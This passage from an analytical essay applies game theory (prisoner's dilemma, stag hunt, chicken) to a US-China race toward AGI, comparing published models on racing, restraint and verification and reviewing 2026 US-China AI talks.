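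Rendall and colleagues say it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that appears harmless. They cite a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risk of a preventive attack, and an April 2025 essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

Those doubts apply best to the present. If leaders could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, they might accept risks they would refuse today, so the danger would be greatest just as one country was about to win. Rendall and colleagues compare this situation with the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war.

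Mueller describes three ways a government can try to prevent an attack. It can harden its data centres, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival. It can do the first two while racing, but the rival may see a hardened, secret site as preparation for the final sprint to AGI. Reassurance is difficult for a government that has announced that it intends to dominate.

Racing would gain a government less if its rival could sabotage the programme before it paid off, and even a failed attempt at sabotage could lead to war. Holding back wouldn't entirely remove the danger of war, since a government that saw its rival pull ahead might also consider attacking. The government's decision should therefore take into account whether racing makes war more likely overall.

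Suppose that in the worked example racing adds a 2% chance of a war ten times as bad as a rival's success, and reduces each side's chance of succeeding safely by one percentage point. The threshold for C then falls from 10.2 to 6.2. If racing instead adds a 5% chance of war, again drawn equally from the two sides' chances of safe success, the threshold falls to 0.2. The government should then race only if losing control of AI would be less than a fifth as bad as a rival's success.

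## When does restraint serve each government's own interest?

In the worked example so far, the rival races whatever the government does. But a rival may instead hold back if it expects the government to do the same. An official who considers only how to respond to a racing rival won't find out whether both countries could have avoided the race.

### Letting the rival choose

Suppose both governments choose between racing and holding back, and neither knows what the other will do. If both race, the risk of losing control is 20%, as before. If only one races, the risk is 15%, and otherwise the racer has an 80% chance of coming first. If both hold back, the risk falls to 2%, and each is equally likely to come first. Both governments agree on C, which measures how bad losing control would be. Each cell gives the government's score and then its rival's.

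| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | -0.02C; -0.02C | -0.51 - 0.15C; 0.51 - 0.15C |
| **Government races** | 0.51 - 0.15C; -0.51 - 0.15C | -0.20C; -0.20C |

If the rival races, the government is in the same position as in the original example and should race when C is below 10.2. If the rival holds back, the government gains 0.51 by racing but adds 13 percentage points of risk, so racing is better only when C is below 0.51 ÷ 0.13, or about 3.9.

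When C is below 3.9, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and score -0.20C, although both would score -0.02C if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect gains by betraying the other, but both would do better if both kept quiet.

When C is between 3.9 and 10.2, each government wants to do whatever the other does. This is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Mutual restraint and a race are each stable once both governments expect them.

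When C is above 10.2, each government holds back whatever the other does. The table below shows one case from each range.

| C | Both hold back | Government races alone | Government holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | -0.04 | 0.21 | -0.81 | -0.40 |
| 6 | -0.12 | -0.39 | -1.41 | -1.20 |
| 20 | -0.40 | -2.49 | -3.51 | -4.00 |

In a stag hunt, the more a government fears losing control, the less it needs to trust its rival before holding back. If C is 4, it should hold back only if it is at least 97% sure that its rival will too. If C is 6, 44% is enough, and if C is 9, about 8% is enough.

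This is a stag hunt because the first country to race adds 13 points of risk and the second adds only 5. If mutual restraint reduced the risk only to 12%, the first racer would add 3 points. With C between 10.2 and 17, each government would then want to race if the other held back, and hold back if the other raced. That is a game of chicken, in which mutual restraint isn't stable. An agreement is therefore much easier to sustain if joint restraint lowers the risk much more than one side's restraint does. This is true in Gan's scenario, where the risk fell by about 7 points when one of three labs adopted the slower pace and by 28 when all three did.

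### When the two governments fear different things

The two governments may disagree about C. Suppose Chinese leaders put it at 12 and American leaders put it at 6. China holds back whatever happens, and American officials who know this can hold back too. If American leaders put C at 2 instead, they race, and China, still holding back, scores -2.31. If Chinese leaders then lower their estimate to 6, they race as well.

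One government that takes the danger lightly is therefore enough to start a race. A government that fears losing control has a reason to persuade its rival to share that fear, even if that means revealing accidents it would rather hide. But it also has a reason not to sound too frightened, because if the rival knows that this government will hold back regardless, the rival can race without worrying about the response.

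### RAND's version of the game

The published models offer similar choices but make different assumptions about risk. In the game that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyse for RAND, each of two countries picks a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country then develops AGI. The model has four quantities:

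- **A** is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
- **B** is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology.
- **x** is the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first when the other accelerates. It is below 0.5.
- **c** is a cost that both countries pay if either of them accelerates, to cover risks such as loss of control, new weapons and war.

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if:

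(0.5 - x) × (A - B) > c

The left side is the benefit of accelerating alone, which is the improvement in a country's odds of coming first multiplied by the value of coming first instead of second. In an invented example with A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.2, the benefit is (0.5 − 0.2) × (10 − 2) = 2.4. Two countries at the baseline pace each expect 6. If c is 1, a country that accelerates alone expects 7.4, so mutual restraint breaks down. If c is 3, it expects only 5.4, and the game becomes a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

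But no country in this model holds back alone, however large c is. Both countries incur c in full as soon as either accelerates, so a country whose rival accelerates avoids none of it by staying slow. In the worked example, restraint against a racing rival still cuts the risk from 20% to 15%, which is why a very fearful government holds back whatever its rival does. If one side's restraint reduced the risk only as much as Gan's model suggests, the stag hunt would cover the range from about 3.4 to 15. If it didn't reduce the risk at all, the range would have no upper limit, as in the RAND model. Abraham and colleagues accept that the game would change if a second accelerating country added to the risk.

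They also study countries that invest year after year without knowing when AGI will arrive. Let p be the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given year, and suppose each country earns something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. If both stick to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when:

((1 - p) ÷ p) × ((0.5 - x) × (A - B) - c) < G

G is the extra yearly income a country gets from mutual restraint, compared with accelerating alone. In the example with c at 1, the middle bracket is 1.4. For restraint to hold, G has to be above about 0.16 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and above 1.4 if it has a 50% chance. So restraint is easier to sustain while AGI is far off.

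However, G may well be negative, because a country that accelerates alone would normally have better products to sell, unless haste caused accidents or a public backlash. Punishment can help solve this problem. Both countries could hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If AGI is distant enough, this threat can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as both countries do better in years of mutual restraint than in years of mutual acceleration. But the threat doesn't deter cheating that goes unnoticed, and it weakens as AGI gets closer because the countries have fewer years of cooperation left to lose.

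### Would a state still prefer to race alone?

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would put states in a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt. They mean states that act mainly to protect their own survival and have no interest in domination for its own sake. Such states want superintelligence only because a rival might get it first. Racing exposes them to war and to loss of control, and even a successful race would concentrate so much power at home that democracy might not survive.

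One objection to restraint is that a state might prefer to race alone, since a rival that keeps its promise to hold back makes it easier for the state to win. In the worked example, a lone racer has a 68% chance of a safe success and should race if C is below 3.9.

Whether the objection succeeds depends partly on what restraint means. Suppose a government is purely defensive, so that it scores its own success at 0 instead of +1. If both sides merely slow down, its rival still has a 49% chance of building AGI first, and even this government would race alone if C were below about 2.5. If both sides agree to build no AGI at all, a rival that complies poses no threat, so the government gains nothing by racing. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore works much better for a ban than for a slower race.

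The case for restraint also depends on whether governments' motives are really defensive. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Amodei's hope that a coalition of democracies could achieve "robust military superiority", and Trump talks about winning. A government that wants to come first for its own sake might refuse a ban even if it trusted its rival completely.

Katzke and Futerman offer a partial answer by arguing that other states would act against a state that raced alone. They think such a state could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence would mean, if it could hide an enormous project, or if its rivals still expected to win. Root (2026), writing for RAND in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic. He starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that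 cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but that both countries end up sabotaging each other. The threat of sabotage makes racing alone less attractive only if sabotage would work, which is doubtful.

### Why a country that is behind may race when the leader pauses

Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May that has not gone through peer review, let one of them start ahead. Their model has four variables:

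- **Capability gap (Δ):** how far the leader is ahead in computing power, research and wealth.
- **Winner's advantage (W):** from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- **Cost of loss of control (C):** how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of a safe win.
- **Uncertainty (σ):** how unpredictable the result of the race is.

Each state either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe, or races, which leaves a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(-Δ/σ)), where Δ is the capability gap. With Δ at 0.2 and σ at 0.1, that is 88%. Racing while the other pauses improves a state's odds as much as adding 0.15 to its capability.

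Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds". In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust, both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race. In Subversion, the leading state pauses but the trailing state races.

The table uses their formulas with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. They score a safe loss at 0 when the winner takes everything, but the worked example scores it at -1, so the table shows their values of C converted to the worked example's scale.

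| World | Two equal states | A leader with an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | C below 4.2 | C below 3.7 |
| Trust | C from 4.2 to 18.7 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Does not occur | C from 3.7 to 8.1 |
| Safe Harmony | C above 18.7 | C above 8.1 |

When C is 7, a laggard has reason to race even if the leader pauses. If both states pause, the laggard has only a 12% chance of winning. Racing while the leader pauses raises that chance to 38% but adds a 6% risk of catastrophe. The gamble is worthwhile for the laggard because it would probably lose anyway. The leader gives up less by pausing. If it raced instead, its chance of winning would rise only from 88% to 97%, and it would add a risk of catastrophe of almost 15%.

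This should worry anyone who thinks America's lead makes it safe for America to pause alone. The leading country might achieve more by making defeat less frightening to the laggard. If the winner shared enough to bring W down to 0.7, the laggard would stop racing once C reached about 5.4 instead of 8.1. Tan's proposal to share the prize would also lower W.

The 15% risk has a weak basis. Roussel and colleagues cite a large survey in which between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and an older survey that put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. But neither survey measured how much risk a race would add. All 15 points are attributed to the race in the model because it assumes that a pause removes the danger completely.

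Their account of uncertainty is also questionable. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for equal states from 4.2 and 18.7 to 2.5 and 5.3, which makes a pause much easier to reach. They interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas one of the two states always builds it, so σ only measures how much luck determines which one. Real doubt about whether anyone could build superintelligence would reduce both the prize and the danger of racing.

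Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control. They cite a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and gained more than 30,000 signatures, and the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain later that year. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter and now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The evidence does suggest that concern has grown. But C in the model reflects the views of the leaders who decide, and a president can read the same letter and still think that losing to China would be worse.

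### Why Tan reaches a different answer

Roussel and colleagues find that a bad enough disaster makes both states pause, but in Tan's model a worse disaster doesn't make them wait. Both results can be right because the states decide at different times.

In the RAND model and in Roussel and colleagues' model, governments choose before the race starts, and the risk depends on what they choose. In Tan's model, states already have AGI that they can deploy, and the risk of disaster is the same whoever goes first, so it doesn't affect whether a state prefers to go first. Similarly, once one country has accelerated in the RAND model, the other incurs c whatever it does, so c no longer affects its decision.

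A government could therefore be right to sign an agreement today and still be tempted to break it in ten years, because each further year of safety research may add less. In Tan's formula, with λ at 0.2, the first year of research raises the chance of safe AGI by 18 percentage points, but the eleventh raises it by only about 2.5. Roussel and colleagues model a single choice, which they list as a limitation. In a longer game, they likewise expect states to pause until more safety work is worth less than getting ahead.

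Both governments would thus be most tempted to break an agreement when they had nearly finished systems and little left to learn from waiting. Signing while neither is close to AGI gives them time to set up inspections before then. They would still be tempted, so the inspections would have to be most effective in the final months.

### How good would inspections have to be?

Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose C is 2 and both governments have agreed to hold back. A government that keeps the agreement scores -0.04, and one that cheats undetected scores 0.21. If the rival notices at once and starts racing too, the government that cheated scores -0.40. Cheating therefore scores worse on average than keeping the agreement when the chance of discovery is above about 41%.

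The chance has to be above 68% if C is 1, but only above 18% if C is 3. Governments that are less afraid of a disaster therefore need better inspections.

Late discovery is much less useful. If C is 2 and the rival notices only when the cheating government is halfway to the full benefit of racing alone, the chance of discovery has to be above 82%. A government that wrongly believed its rival was cheating could also start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

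Inspectors could look for three things:

| Target | How to check it | What inspectors could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Count advanced chips as they leave the factory and match them to registered data centres | Smuggled chips, old stockpiles, and chips that a country rents abroad |
| Data centres | Use satellite images, electricity records and visits | What the computers are doing, and work that a country splits among many small sites |
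| Training runs | Compare records from the chips with what the developer declared, and repeat parts of the training | Better methods that need less computing, and research that looks like ordinary use |

Chips are the most promising place to start because so few companies can make the best ones. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced machines for printing them. But inspectors would have to count chips in more than one country. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, including chips they could rent in overseas data centres, which a count limited to China would have missed. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* also mentions an American investigation into possible chip smuggling.

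The largest data centres are hard to hide, because they need huge buildings, cooling equipment and as much electricity as a city. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would play little part in the wider economy, as was true of weapons whose limits states have successfully verified. This seems doubtful, because a company could train a dangerous model on the same chips it uses to answer customers' questions, and the leading American laboratories are commercial businesses whose products are already part of the economy.

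Checking what happens on the chips is the hardest task. An agreement might limit the computing used in any one training run, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing, so a limit that was strict one year could be loose the next. A laboratory could also use thousands of copies of an existing model to do AI research, which from outside might look like ordinary customer use. OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing in the summer of 2026, and a foreign inspector would start with far less information.

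A government may also refuse adequate inspections, because a rival who can examine its code closely enough to confirm that it is safe may be able to copy it. Inspectors could partly avoid this risk by using sealed equipment that reports only whether a training run broke the rules, but each side would have to trust equipment that the other had helped to build.

Abraham and colleagues name nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as examples of rivals accepting restraint because they shared a danger. But the convention had no inspections, and after signing it in 1972 the Soviet Union built a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. The United States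 had given up its own biological weapons and for years didn't know the scale of the Soviet programme.

### How far have Washington and Beijing gone?

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. The two governments discussed AI again in September 2026, during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the talks.

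When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of the technology and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They are nearly identical, but the American text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, so the American title doesn't mean the talks are specifically about machines that far exceed human abilities.

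Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that he would rather not open up American AI to China while his country was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the lead at a year or more. If he is right, the laggard's temptation in Roussel and colleagues' model applies to China. If the lead is only a few months, the two countries are closer to the equal states in the worked example.

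On 10 November, Bessent said the next talks would cover how each side tests advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could be useful because, in the RAND model, restraint becomes stable only if both countries believe the danger outweighs the benefit of coming first. Officials who have seen the same AI system fail the same test are more likely to agree that it does.

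The incident channel could also shorten delays like the one before Australia learned of the Medicare breach. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert. Because the channel relies on each government to report its own accidents, it is useful for preventing misunderstandings but not for detecting cheating.

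Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump's position was less clear. He said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited by Mint. Yet he told the summit the same day that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported.

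The two statements are compatible if Trump would accept rules he and Xi agreed between themselves but not rules from an international body. Such a deal is roughly what the game requires. But he hasn't described any such rules, and his opposition to anything that would "control" the technology seems to rule out limits on its development.

The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the written statements after the talks did not include this. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's account of the meeting mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. The article adds that Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep humans in charge of decisions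 to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how anyone would verify compliance with the new understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Keeping people involved in military decisions could make an accidental war less likely, and it doesn't slow frontier AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent insists that the agreement has nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

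The competition had intensified that week. China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected to the new American limits on remote access to chips. Those limits may help the United States stay ahead, but they also make China more likely to see an American offer of restraint as just a way to lock in the American lead.

Some American politicians want their government to go much further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports. Pausing alone would make sense for a US government that put C above 10.2 or expected China to follow. That expectation would be only a guess unless China's government announced a similar pause and let others check it.

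The two governments scheduled their next AI talks for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December. So far, much depends on the two men themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and an agreement to hold back AGI would have to bind his successor.
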